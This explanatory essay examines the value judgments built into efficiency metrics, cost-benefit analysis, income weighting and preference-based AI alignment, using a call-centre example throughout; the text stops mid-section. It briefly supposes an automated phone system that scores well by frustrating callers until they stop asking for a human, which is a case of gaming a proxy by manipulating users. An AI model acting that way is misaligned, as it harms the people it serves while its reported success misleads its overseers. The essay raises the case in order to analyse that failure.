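# Efficiency metrics and their hidden value judgments in the design of AI objectives

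## What does an efficiency metric measure, and where do value judgments enter it?

An efficiency metric compares what an activity produces with what it uses up. Examples include calls answered per hour, cost per patient and miles per gallon. Companies and governments have long used such figures to judge workers, machines and departments. Developers now use them to train and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and buyers consult them when deciding whether a system should take over work that people do.

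Critics say that efficiency metrics rest on unstated value judgments (claims that something is good or bad, or worth more or less than something else). The harshest critics say that anyone who builds a system to maximise speed and cut cost has already decided that human slowness, fragility and expense are faults. Defenders reply that efficiency only means not wasting things, and that waste helps nobody. Much of the disagreement depends on what the metrics include.

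### Efficiency and its near relations

*Measuring Productivity* (2001), a manual for statisticians from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the usual definition of productivity as the volume of output divided by the volume of input. A bakery that makes 400 loaves with 20 hours of labour produces 20 loaves an hour. The manual adds that people measure productivity for different purposes and in different ways. Some want to track technical change. Others want to know how close a factory comes to the maximum output physically possible with its inputs and technology, which is efficiency in the engineer's sense.

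Productivity can rise without a gain in efficiency. HM Treasury's *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025), the British finance ministry's rulebook for reporting savings, defines efficiency as spending less for the same or greater output, or getting more output for the same money. If an office loses half its staff and a third of its output, output per person rises by a third, but the Treasury's rules don't count this as an efficiency gain because the office now does less. Cancelling a programme to save its budget doesn't count for the same reason, and much of what people resent as "efficiency" wouldn't count either.

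Cost-effectiveness is the money spent per unit of a stated outcome, so it can be used to compare different ways of reaching that outcome. A health department that wants to eradicate a disease might find that doing so through vaccination costs less than through treatment. Economic efficiency is broader and concerns how well a whole society uses its resources. In one common version, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, a change counts as efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they actually compensate them.

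### Objectives, constraints and proxies

Suppose a company trains an AI system to answer its support line. The company wants callers' problems solved, but its software cannot detect whether that has happened when a call ends. The developers therefore use something the software can detect, and give the system one point each time a caller hangs up without asking for a person.

The reward function is the rule that assigns points to the system's behaviour during reinforcement learning, a training method that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The total of the points is the objective, the quantity that the developers train the system to maximise (or minimise, for costs or errors). The hang-up is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the company cares about. A constraint is a limit that applies however many points the system could gain by breaking it, such as a ban on reading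 out account details before callers prove their identity. The developers may later compare the system with other systems or with people on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers.

The objective favours speed, even though no one in this story has used the word efficiency, because shorter calls leave time for more calls and so more points. The system also gets the same point whether a caller gets help or gives up in disgust.

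### The choices behind the number

The same difficulty arises with human staff, where the arithmetic is easier to see. Two advisers each cost 200 dollars a day, and each call is about one problem.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls closed | 30 | 20 |
| Problems settled | 18 | 19 |
| Cost per call | $6.67 | $10.00 |
| Cost per settled problem | $11.11 | $10.53 |

Adviser A does much better than B on cost per call, but B does slightly better on cost per settled problem. Both figures are correct, and more careful measurement would not make them agree, because they rest on different ideas of what the service is for. Oddly, cost per call also counts a problem that takes three calls to settle as three units of output.

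*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, which gave a randomly chosen group of its customer-service agents an AI assistant that suggested diagnoses and solutions during chats. Agents with the assistant finished chats sooner and got better ratings from customers, but the share of customers who came back with the same issue within three days did not change significantly. Among the agents who had the best ratings beforehand, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. A manager who counts chats per hour would call the assistant a success, while one who counts problems that stay solved would see no gain on average and a loss among the best agents. Ni and colleagues do not conclude that repeat contacts are the true measure, because they think a count of resolutions alone would miss the value customers get from quicker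 and better-handled service. This is also a reasonable value judgment.

Measuring the input also involves choices. The 200 dollars covers the adviser's day but not the callers' time, which an organisation can count in several ways. In September 2025 the average wait on the US Social Security Administration's national phone line was 7, 19 or 62 minutes, depending on the measure. The agency's "average speed of answer" was 7 minutes. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), that average counts everyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. People who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average, and people who chose the callback waited about 62 minutes for it. Roughly 25 million calls that year ended without service, and none of the three averages includes the time those callers spent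 waiting.

The inspectors recalculated the agency's figures and found them accurate, but which figures the public should see remained in dispute. Agency staff told the inspectors that the published selection reflected what a changing leadership (five commissioners or acting commissioners in one year) thought most important for the public. According to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), the commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers that the agency changed its metrics so as not to discourage people from calling. That may be a decent reason, but it depends on a judgment about what would be good for callers, which accuracy alone could not provide.

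The ranking also depends on prices. Leaving something out of the sum has the same effect as including it at a price of zero. Suppose that every caller whose problem goes unsettled spends an hour afterwards putting things right. That makes twelve hours for A's callers and one hour for B's. At 10 dollars an hour, A's day now costs 320 dollars and B's costs 210, so B is cheaper even per call, at 10.50 dollars against 10.67. B becomes cheaper per call once an hour is valued above about 9.50 dollars. Someone has to decide what a caller's hour is worth, and a manager who has never thought about it has in effect valued it at zero.

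An efficiency metric depends on a choice about whose gains and losses to count. HM Treasury's framework lets a department report the time that a new computer system saves its staff as a monetisable benefit. When a department shortens the time a member of the public needs to resolve a query, the framework classes the benefit as unquantifiable and outside its scope. It does so because it exists to track budgets, and it tells departments to report such benefits by other means. Still, a manager who looks only at the efficiency return will see the time saved for staff but not the time saved for the public. The OECD manual similarly leaves out what households produce for themselves from productivity figures. If a hospital sends patients home early and their relatives nurse them, such figures do not include the relatives' work.

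An efficiency metric can also cover only part of an organisation. In July 2025 the Social Security Administration began moving about 1,000 employees a day from its local offices to the national phone line, and the average speed of answer improved from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. On those days the employees did no local office work. Managers said they had seen no major problems in the offices so far, but the SSA Office of the Inspector General did not audit the office side, so its report doesn't show how much of the improvement was an overall gain and how much was service shifted from the offices to the phones.

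The measurement period also matters. If A's twelve dissatisfied callers ring back next week, a monthly count of calls counts them in A's favor twice, while a monthly count of settled problems shows the extra work they caused. When a project slips by six months, the department saves money this year at the expense of the next, and HM Treasury's framework does not allow it to report that as an efficiency saving.

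### Value choices in optimization generally

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) made a similar case about optimization as a whole in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*. Optimization is the branch of mathematics that finds the best decision according to a stated measure, and it underlies logistics software and most machine learning. The standard task is to choose a decision x that maximizes an objective f(x), subject to constraints such as g(x) ≤ 0. An efficiency metric is one objective a designer can use as f.

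Value judgments enter most visibly in f, because the designer has to specify which goals count and how much weight each gets. They also enter in x. A model for setting a regulatory fine may reduce the decision to one number, the size of the fine, and leave out who decides on fines and whether they should. Measurement also involves choices. A transit model may represent a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level.

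People often express ethical concerns as constraints. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport. Private firms might maximise profit subject to a required level of access for poor neighbourhoods, or a public agency might maximise access subject to a budget. Both arrangements include access and money, but they can lead to very different bus services. A constraint has no influence once a decision satisfies it, so a profit-seeking firm will tend to provide only the required minimum. Similarly, if a manager minimises cost per call and requires the two advisers to settle at least 60 percent of problems, A meets the requirement with exactly 60 percent and wins on cost, while B gets no credit for settling 95 percent.

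The paper goes on to describe six problems that designers tend to neglect:

- Designers can leave a value out or put it in the wrong place. A shirt company that minimises the cost of its textiles may end up with a factory where conditions are dangerous. A carmaker that made safety its only objective would build a car that never left the garage.
- They can draw the boundaries of a decision badly. A transit authority that sets its carpool lanes first and its tolls afterwards ignores the effect of each on the other. Predictive policing software sends officers to places where police recorded crime before, and the records that result send them there again.
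- They can forget that several parties have a stake. A company board with no union representative may conclude that the best use of earnings is to pay dividends.
- They can measure the wrong thing, or the right thing badly. Investors who applied a famous formula for choosing a portfolio found that it put too much money into exactly those assets whose returns they had estimated worst. Using health costs as a proxy for health needs is another case.
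- They can take shortcuts in the computation and not say so. A delivery firm might drop some real restrictions on its routes to make the problem solvable, and then present the answer as optimal for the original problem.
- They can treat the word "optimal" as a justification. Swap "maximise" for "minimise" and the worst available decision becomes the optimal one, and with suitable limits and a suitable objective any decision at all is the solution to some optimization problem.

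This is a conceptual paper. Several of its examples are toy cases and the real ones come from other research, so it doesn't show how common each problem is. Laufer and colleagues say they do not think the choices in an optimization are inevitably harmful. They conclude that somebody makes those choices and should be able to defend them.

### From waterwheels to public policy

The modern idea of efficiency came out of engineering. Alexander (2008), in *The Mantra of Efficiency*, traces its spread from the study of machines to the management of people, and argues that a wish for mastery and control links its many forms. Sutton (2009), reviewing the book, describes how the British engineer John Smeaton built model waterwheels in the eighteenth century to find out how the flow of water and the design of the wheel affected the output. In 1910 an efficiency consultant told an American hearing that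 better methods could save the railways a million dollars a day. The word soon appeared in church bulletins and in advice on diets and child rearing. The best-known text of the efficiency movement is *The Principles of Scientific Management* (Taylor, 1911). Its author, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, proposed to time and standardise each movement a worker made, announced that "in the future the system must be first", and recommended the same principles for homes, farms, churches, universities and government departments.

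In *The Limits of “Thinking like an Economist”*, the sociologist Elizabeth Popp Berman traces the use of efficiency in US public policy to two groups who brought their methods to Washington between the 1960s and the 1980s. Analysts from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, taught the Defense Department and then the social policy agencies to compare programmes by cost-effectiveness. Economists who studied industries persuaded lawyers and regulators that markets should serve allocative efficiency, meaning that resources go where they do most good in economic terms. Berman thinks this style of reasoning, which many people saw as politically neutral, had values of its own, efficiency above all, and crowded out others. For example, advocates of national health insurance had argued that medical care was a right, but anyone who judged policies by efficiency would prefer means-tested benefits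 and charges for patients. Berman is critical of the change and wants politicians to argue openly for other values. The history supports the claim that efficiency often prevailed over equality and universal rights, but it doesn't show that efficiency was the wrong choice in any particular case.

### Three forms of the charge

Critics who say that efficiency metrics hide value judgments may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that every efficiency metric rests on value choices. The middle claim is that the usual choices count human time, vulnerability and pay only as costs. The strongest adds that counting them only as costs treats them as defects.

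The weak form is true, as the two advisers prove, but it shows very little. We can know that somebody chose a measure without knowing which value judgments they made. A manager who adopts cost per settled problem and puts a high price on callers' time has made value choices, just as a manager who counts calls has. The weak form also applies equally to whatever a critic would like to measure instead. It gives people a reason to ask for an explanation, but no reason to expect that the explanation will be bad.

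The middle form is a claim about common practice, so it needs evidence about practice. Mintzberg (2025), in *Musk is doing a number on efficiency*, gives a reason to expect it to hold. Costs are usually easier to measure than benefits, and economic costs are easier to measure than social ones, so efficiency in practice comes to mean whatever is easiest to measure. For example, most people asked what an efficient restaurant is think of quick service before the food. Mintzberg, a management scholar, argues from examples like this one and has no survey data. The adviser's 200 dollars fits the pattern, since it is also somebody's income but enters the ratio only as an expense. Other practice fits less well, since Alibaba records how customers felt about a chat and the Social Security Administration made shorter waits for the public an explicit goal. Even there, callers' time counts only as something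 to reduce, so a long talk that a lonely caller was glad of would make both advisers look worse.

The strong form does not follow from the middle one without a further argument. Calling something a cost means that less of it would be better for the same result, while calling it a defect means that it falls short of how it ought to be. A hospital counts its nurses' hours as a cost because those hours are scarce and could help other patients, which is nearly the opposite of thinking that something is wrong with nurses.

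One of Taylor's own cases comes nearer to the strong form. At a factory that made steel balls for bicycles, about 120 young women checked the balls for flaws. The managers cut the working day from ten and a half hours to eight and a half, added rest breaks, and set up secret double-checking to maintain quality. They also kept only the inspectors with quick perception. Afterward, 35 women did the work of 120, accuracy was up by two thirds, and wages were 80 to 100 percent higher. The selection meant laying off, in Taylor's words, "many of the most intelligent, hardest working, and most trustworthy girls", and his list of benefits to the workers covers only those who stayed. In that calculation slow perception counted only against a worker, as the middle form says, and it outweighed every other quality the women had. Yet Taylor called the layoffs unfortunate, and when he elsewhere called "slow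 working" the greatest evil afflicting working people, he meant deliberate idling. He judged the inspectors' fitness for one job, and a critic who reads this as a verdict on the women themselves needs a further argument.

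## Is economic efficiency a neutral standard?

In the 1930s a group of economists tried to define efficiency for a whole economy in a way that people of any political view could accept. They took each person's wants as given and avoided comparing one person's welfare with another's. If they succeeded, the designer of a phone system or a reward function could use their standard and leave the contested judgments to voters. Cost-benefit analysis still depends on their work.

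### What the founders wanted to keep out

Earlier British economists had judged policies by adding up the benefits to everyone. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, explains that others came to distrust this method because it requires economists to compare the satisfaction that different people get from their wealth. Lionel Robbins, the economist most associated with the objection, held that such comparisons are ethical assumptions and that economists should not present them as science. According to Mises Wire, a site devoted to the free-market Austrian school of economics, Robbins did not call the comparisons meaningless in a 1938 comment on the subject, although people often credit him with this stronger view. Robbins (1997), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, which reprints the comment, describes the practical implications of the disagreement as very slender.

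The Corn Laws, British tariffs on imported grain that Parliament repealed in 1846, became the test case for this question. Repeal promised cheaper bread but cost landlords money. *Welfare Economics*, an encyclopedia article, recounts how the economist Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the community's gain exceeds the landlords' loss only if we treat everyone affected as equal in some sense. Nicholas Kaldor replied the next year that this assumption was unnecessary, because the government could tax the people who gained, pay the landlords for their losses, and leave everyone at least as well off as before.

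Hicks turned this reply into a general theory, starting from an idea of the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A state of the economy is Pareto efficient if no change can make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Hicks compared people's preferences to thermometers that work on different principles. An economist who wants an average reading has to choose weights, and equal weights are one choice among many. But if one thermometer rises and none falls, the economist can call that an improvement without choosing weights.

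Almost every real policy makes somebody worse off and so fails Pareto's test. Hicks pointed out that any change in prices helps people on one side of the market and hurts people on the other. He therefore adopted Kaldor's solution, now known as the compensation test or Kaldor-Hicks test. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, and politicians decide whether the winners should actually pay. The compensation test was meant to keep the question of who should get what out of economics, just as Pareto's test was meant to keep out comparisons of welfare.

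Cost-benefit analysis puts the compensation test into practice. Analysts estimate each person's willingness to pay, the most money that person would give up to get or keep something. They add the winners' amounts, subtract the losers', and recommend the change if the result is positive. The paper *CBA Generalized* describes economists as split into two camps since 1939. One camp accepts only Pareto's test unless the economist states some value judgments openly, while the other accepts Kaldor and Hicks's test and, with it, cost-benefit analysis.

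### What the tests leave open

Pareto efficiency rules out very little. Suppose one family owns all the grain in a valley during a famine and would rather keep it. This allocation is Pareto efficient, because feeding anyone else would leave the owners with less than they want. Hicks wrote that an economy has indefinitely many possible optima, which differ in how people share the wealth. Pareto's standard works as intended as a test for waste, but it becomes misleading when someone calls a state "optimal" and expects listeners to conclude that it is good.

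The compensation test covers many more cases, but it has a different problem. Suppose a company plans to replace the person who answers its phone with an automated line. The quicker service is worth 2 dollars to each of 100 customers who earn 60,000 dollars a year. Another 10 customers, who earn 15,000 dollars, find the automated line hard to use, and each would pay 12 dollars to keep a human. The gains come to 200 dollars and the losses to 120, so the change passes the test. If each winner paid 1.20 dollars, every loser could receive 12 dollars and each winner would still be 80 cents ahead.

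In practice the company will not set up the fund. Duke University's *Welfare Economics* (2023), a set of lecture slides, reports that Hicks considered the test perfectly objective because the compensation is only hypothetical, and that critics accused its supporters of bringing in comparisons between people "through the back door". The critics have a good point. If the fund pays out, nobody loses and Pareto's test would have been enough. If it doesn't, the claim that the winners could compensate the losers is still neutral, but anyone who recommends the automated line has to think that 200 dollars to some people matters more than 120 dollars to others, which is the kind of comparison the compensation test was supposed to avoid.

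Hicks was more careful about this than many later users of the test. He wrote that economic progress "has accumulated a roll of victims" because reformers had usually not paid compensation. He did not think they always should, since he saw that as a question of distribution on which people's interests conflict. But he advised economists to consider each reform together with a workable compensation scheme, and to include the cost of the scheme itself. He expected many reforms with small gains to fail on that basis. The phone line might fail too, since identifying and paying the ten customers could cost more than the 80-dollar surplus.

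In 1941, Tibor Scitovsky found that the test can favour a change and then, once the change has happened, favour reversing it. Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Bob, would both rather have one loaf and one cheese than two of either.

| | Ann has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 2 loaves | 1 cheese |
| Policy 2 | 1 loaf | 2 cheeses |

In a move from policy 1 to policy 2, Ann loses a loaf and Bob gains a cheese. Bob could give Ann the extra cheese. She would then have one of each, which she likes better than two loaves, and Bob would still have the cheese he started with. If Ann gave back a thin slice of the cheese, both would be better off. So policy 2 passes. In a move back to policy 1, Ann gains a loaf and Bob loses a cheese. If Ann gave Bob the loaf, he would have one of each, which he likes better than two cheeses. So policy 1 passes as well.

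The reversal happens because what a loaf or a cheese is worth to someone depends on what that person already has, and the hypothetical payments never change what anyone has. If Bob really handed over the cheese, neither neighbour would agree to go back. Scitovsky proposed that a change should count as an improvement only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. This removes the contradiction, but in Ann and Bob's case neither the change nor its reversal then counts as an improvement. Reversals are mainly a risk when changes are large compared with what people own. A 2-dollar gain from a phone line will hardly change what anyone would pay for anything else, so Scitovsky's result matters less for small projects than for, say, a reform of a country's trade.

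### Whose dollars count

Willingness to pay depends on how much someone wants a thing and how much money they have. Each of the ten customers would give up 0.08 percent of a year's income to keep a human on the phone. The automated line is worth about 0.003 percent of a year's income to each of the other hundred. The ten, who are poorer, each offer six times as many dollars as the others, but 24 times as large a share of their income.

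One way to correct for this is to weight each dollar in inverse proportion to the income of the person who gains or loses it. If a dollar counts as one for someone who earns 60,000, it counts as four for someone who earns 15,000. The gain stays at 200 but the loss rises from 120 to 480, so the automated line fails. If willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, 480 dollars is what the ten customers would offer if they earned as much as the others.

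The result also depends on who holds the right at the start. Asking customers what they would pay to keep a human assumes that the company may remove the human and that customers must buy the service back. If customers had a right to speak to a person, the natural question would be how much they would accept to give it up. That amount could be higher because it isn't limited by what they can afford. If each of the ten asked for 25 dollars, the loss would be 250 dollars and the automated line would fail the efficiency test even without weights.

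In *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018), the legal scholar Zachary Liscow argues that efficient policies can favor the rich across many areas of public policy. He distinguishes efficient policies that systematically give equally to rich and poor from those that systematically give more to the rich. The difference depends on how willingness to pay changes with income. A review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship, says richer people will pay more for cleaner air, better roads, better schools and shorter lines at polling places, among other things. If a city cleans the air wherever residents would pay most for it, the rich districts get the clean air, even if the city never charges them.

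This weakens a common defence of the compensation test, that wins and losses even out over many projects. They may even out if the winners vary more or less at random from project to project, but not if choosing projects by willingness to pay keeps favouring the same people. Liscow would still support efficient policies when the poor receive compensation or when policies of that type tend to benefit rich and poor equally.

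Valuing time by pay gives less weight to a poorer caller's wait on a phone line. In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews US federal regulations, issued new instructions for cost-benefit analysis, *Circular A-4* (2023). A footnote allows analysts to use workers' pay as a proxy for the value of their working time and, with caveats and for lack of a better measure, to value the time of people without jobs in the same way. Counting only wages and assuming a 2,000-hour working year, an hour is worth $30 for someone who earns $60,000 a year and $7.50 for someone who earns $15,000. If both wait an hour on hold, the poorer caller's wait counts a quarter as much. Weighting these values in inverse proportion to income would make the two hours count equally.

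### The American experiment with weights

The 2023 circular also invited agencies to use such weights. OMB gave a formula for the weight on a group's gains and losses:

weight = (the group's median income ÷ US median income)^(−1.4)

The number 1.4 is an elasticity, which describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as their income rises. At an elasticity of zero, a dollar is worth the same to everyone, while at one, its value falls in proportion to income, as in the weights above. OMB chose 1.4 as a reasonable estimate, which makes a dollar count about seven times as much for the ten phone customers as for the hundred. The table again gives a dollar a weight of one for people who earn $60,000, which does not affect the comparison.

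| Elasticity | A dollar at 15,000 counts as | Gain | Loss | Automated line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 120 | passes |
| 0.37 | 1.67 | 200 | 200 | ties |
| 1 | 4 | 200 | 480 | fails |
| 1.4 | 7 | 200 | 836 | fails |

OMB noted in the same circular that any total of costs and benefits uses weights. The traditional method gives every dollar the same weight regardless of who gets it, so OMB called the usual label, "unweighted", inaccurate. Hicks had made a similar point in 1939, calling equal weights one possible system among others. Official practice already departed from equal dollar weights in one important case. OMB told agencies to use the same value for a reduction in the risk of death whatever the income of the people protected, and explained that this amounts to weighting by income.

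The weights were optional. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, note that agencies still had to publish the traditional totals beside any weighted ones. Agencies could treat the weighted total as their main estimate unless it was less informative about people's welfare than the traditional one.

The circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 1, 2025. On January 31, 2025, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) directed OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version, which OMB did in February. In April, OMB's director also replaced a companion document on federal programmes with guidelines from 1992 (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The January order also required the total added cost of new regulations in the 2025 fiscal year, after subtracting the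 savings from repeals, to be significantly less than zero. This target ignores benefits, so a regulation could easily pass the Kaldor-Hicks test and still make the target harder to meet.

American agencies therefore went back to weighting each dollar equally. There are arguments for doing so, but the analysis still uses weights.

### What people want and what is good for them

Income weights correct for differences in how much money people have, but they still treat what people want as the measure of what is good for them. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen also objected to this. He criticized welfarism, the view that states of affairs should be judged only by the welfare of the people in them. Economists usually understand welfare as happiness or satisfied desire.

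The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* presents Sen's argument that people who live with deprivation for a long time often stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. Philosophers call these lowered desires adaptive preferences. Similarly, a very sick person may say, and believe, that their health is fine. A measure that relies on what people want will therefore understate how badly off they are, and the error will be worst for those who have been deprived the longest.

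Suppose the ten phone customers have dealt with automated lines for years and no longer expect anyone to help them. Each now says that talking to a human is worth 2 dollars. The measured loss falls from 120 dollars to 20, or only about 139 with OMB's weights, so the automated line passes even though the customers' calls go as badly as before. Weights can't correct for this because they only multiply the losses people report.

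Sen also objected to adding up welfare without regard to who has it. A disabled person may need expensive equipment to get as much welfare from an income as someone else does. A society that put each dollar where it produced the most additional welfare would move money away from sick and disabled people, because they get less welfare from each extra dollar. Income weights do not solve this problem, since they treat two people with the same income alike. Sen proposed looking instead at what people are able to do and be.

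The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson take a middle position in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009). They agree that satisfying people's preferences is different from making them better off, because people act on false beliefs and sometimes want things for the sake of others. But preferences can still be good evidence of what benefits people, if they are thinking of their own interests and judge them reasonably well. On this view, an analyst can place a lot of trust in the answers of customers who have recently used both kinds of phone line, but much less in those of customers who gave up on reaching a person years ago. For the second group, it would be better to check how their calls turned out.

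Hausman and McPherson's approach makes cost-benefit analysis easier to defend, but the analysis can no longer claim to be neutral because the analyst has to decide when people are good judges of their own interests. Hicks had dismissed as a prophet or social reformer any investigator who decides what is good for society, and the analyst now has to do a little of that.

### The case for efficient projects and separate transfers

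The best defence of economic efficiency is that distribution matters, but projects are the wrong place to deal with it. Suppose the company in the earlier example installs the automated phone line, collects 1.50 dollars from each of the hundred winners, and gives 15 dollars to each of the ten losers. The winners are each 50 cents ahead, and the losers each have 15 dollars in exchange for something they valued at 12. Everyone is better off than if the company had kept the human for the losers' sake.

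The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that governments should choose legal rules for efficiency and redistribute through taxes and benefits. Suppose a legislature wants to help the poor and changes a legal rule so that people lose more under it the more they earn. The rule then discourages work much as a higher income tax would, because each extra dollar of earnings is worth less to them. It also serves its original purpose less well, because the legislature has moved it away from the most efficient version. An income tax that redistributes the same amount also discourages work, but it leaves the legal rule unchanged.

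Defenders add that ignoring costs can hurt the poor. Suppose a benefits office can process a change of address for 1 dollar by machine or 10 dollars by clerk. Each change a clerk handles then uses 9 dollars that could have paid for work on difficult claims, and the people with those claims may be poorer than the people who have moved house.

Weights can also produce waste. With an elasticity of 1.4, a dollar to someone who earns 10,000 counts as 25 dollars to someone who earns 100,000. A project that costs the poorer person 1 dollar and brings the richer one 24 would fail the weighted test, even though the richer person could pay the poorer one 2 dollars and leave both better off. The elasticity is also open to dispute. Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function*, argues that OMB's function is not society's, and advised OMB in a peer review of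 the draft circular to drop the weights. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance*, would base the main estimate on ordinary market values and show separately how groups fare, so that officials can weigh the two themselves. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, point to problems with models and data, because analysts must know who gains and loses before they can weight anything.

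Others think the difficulties are manageable. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues for weights that make a recorded dollar represent the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng answers Robbins's objection more directly and defends comparisons between people, partly by suggesting that the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice could serve as a common unit. Few people would accept that unit as settled science. Still, doubt about the right elasticity doesn't justify choosing zero, which is as specific a choice as 1.4 and less plausible. The exact figure hardly matters in the phone example, because the automated line fails at any elasticity above 0.37.

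A more moderate defence treats the simple test as a proxy. Choi (2023), in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, denies that efficiency is meaningfully biased and suggests that rougher versions of it can stand in for standards that are sounder in theory but too hard to compute, such as maximising social welfare. This is reasonable when winners and losers have similar incomes, but much less so when the losers are known to be poorer, because the proxy then errs in a predictable direction.

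The argument for separate transfers depends on someone making them. Hayashi (2015), in *Equity and Efficiency in Rule Design*, also on Jotwell, calls Kaplow and Shavell's logic unassailable under their model's assumptions, but thinks people have often taken it to prove more than it does. One reason it proves less is the problem of the second best, which is that when one part of a system is far from ideal, making another part ideal on its own terms can make the whole worse. Kaplow and Shavell's advice is sound if taxes and benefits already do what a society wants for its poor, but if they fall short, an efficient rule that hurts the poor may do damage that nothing else repairs.

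In Taylor's bicycle-ball factory, for example, 35 inspectors took over the work of 120 for higher pay. If the old wage is one unit, the owners' savings and the extra pay of the women who stayed add up to 85 units, whatever the size of the raise. That equals what the 85 dismissed women had earned. Accuracy also improved, hours were shorter, and some of the dismissed women presumably found other work, so the change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test unless the extra checking and supervision cost a great deal. But none of those 85 units went to the women who lost their jobs. Hicks, who discussed the closing of redundant firms, wanted economists to be "very sure" that what a firm discards will move to more productive uses.

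The phone company is in a similar position. It can't tax the hundred customers, it doesn't know which ten are struggling, and no legislature will adjust the income tax because of one phone line. If the company calls the automated line efficient and says poverty is the government's business, it is relying on the government to compensate those ten customers, which it has no reason to expect. A government that sets both the rules and the taxes can use Kaplow and Shavell's argument in good faith, but a company or agency that controls only the project must either consider who loses or accept that it has decided their losses are worth it.

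### Satisfied preferences as an objective for AI

AI developers have inherited part of this way of thinking. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise what they call the preferentist approach to alignment, the project of making AI systems act reliably on human values. They identify four assumptions that often go together:

- People act, roughly, so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a single numerical scale can represent those preferences.
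- A rational agent maximises expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

A common training method shows how the assumptions work in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from an AI system and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward function that predicts those choices, and then train the system to score highly on it. The usual model of the person choosing is

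P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, E[U(c)] is the utility the person expects from it, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Choices are random when β is zero and come closer to perfect as it grows. The model allows for random slips but not for errors that all go the same way, such as those of people who have learned not to ask for much. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Sen on this point and argue that an AI system needs a further standard to decide which changes in a person's preferences it should respect.

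The old problem of weights returns when a system serves many people. The usual theoretical argument relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person, and the AI system too, maximises expected utility, that everyone holds the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of the people's utilities:

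U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights separately, on the ground that a fair judge should imagine having the same chance of being anyone. Hicks's thermometers raise the same problem, which again has to be settled on ethical grounds.

In practice, developers usually pool the choices of many raters. Other researchers have shown that this amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that uses the order in which people rank the options. Suppose the 110 phone customers rated the two services in this way. The automated line would win by 100 to 10. Nobody's income would matter, so this method avoids the bias towards the rich that comes with willingness to pay. But it also ignores how strongly the ten customers feel, which the 12 dollars at least recorded. (Raters are often paid workers rather than customers, so whether people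 like the ten take part at all depends on whom the developer hires.)

An AI system can also change what people want, usually more directly than a bridge or a clean-air rule does. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it can't distinguish a system that respects their choices from one that gets compliance by shaping their wants. For example, a phone system that frustrated callers until they stopped asking to speak to a person would score increasingly well on a measure of satisfied requests.

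Defenders of preferences reply that the system can aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer, rather than at whatever they happen to choose now. That deals with mistakes, including that of a caller who doesn't know a human is available. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but they doubt that it covers people whose values really have changed, for example under oppression or addiction, because such people may not be missing any information.

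Their alternative is to align each system with standards that suit its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. They think current training already does this to some extent, since raters often judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally like it. The standard for a benefits helpline might be that every caller gets a claim properly heard, including callers who have stopped expecting it. A defender of preferences can answer that people bring their preferences, including adapted ones, to any negotiation, and somebody still has to decide who takes part. Both objections are fair, but a written standard at least gives the ten customers something to appeal to when the phone line fails them, even if they would no longer pay 12 dollars for a human.

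## Are human slowness, fragility and expense defects?

A company that replaces the people who answer its phones with software can usually say that people work more slowly, fall ill and cost more. Even if that is true, these traits need not be defects, because each can be bad in one setting, harmless in another, and part of something good in a third.

### Waiting and taking time

One way to tell whether slowness is a defect is to imagine getting the same result immediately and ask whether anything would be missing. A patient who spends two hours in a waiting room would lose nothing by seeing the same doctor at once, but a woman who spends two hours at her father's bedside would lose most of what she came for if the visit shrank to ten minutes.

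Learning falls in between. An essay in the magazine Prospect argues that the slow work of figuring things out teaches people to assess evidence and question their own prejudices, and that a society always looking for shortcuts to knowledge will get worse at learning. This is convincing when applied to a student who is writing an essay only to learn how to argue, but less so for someone checking a train time.

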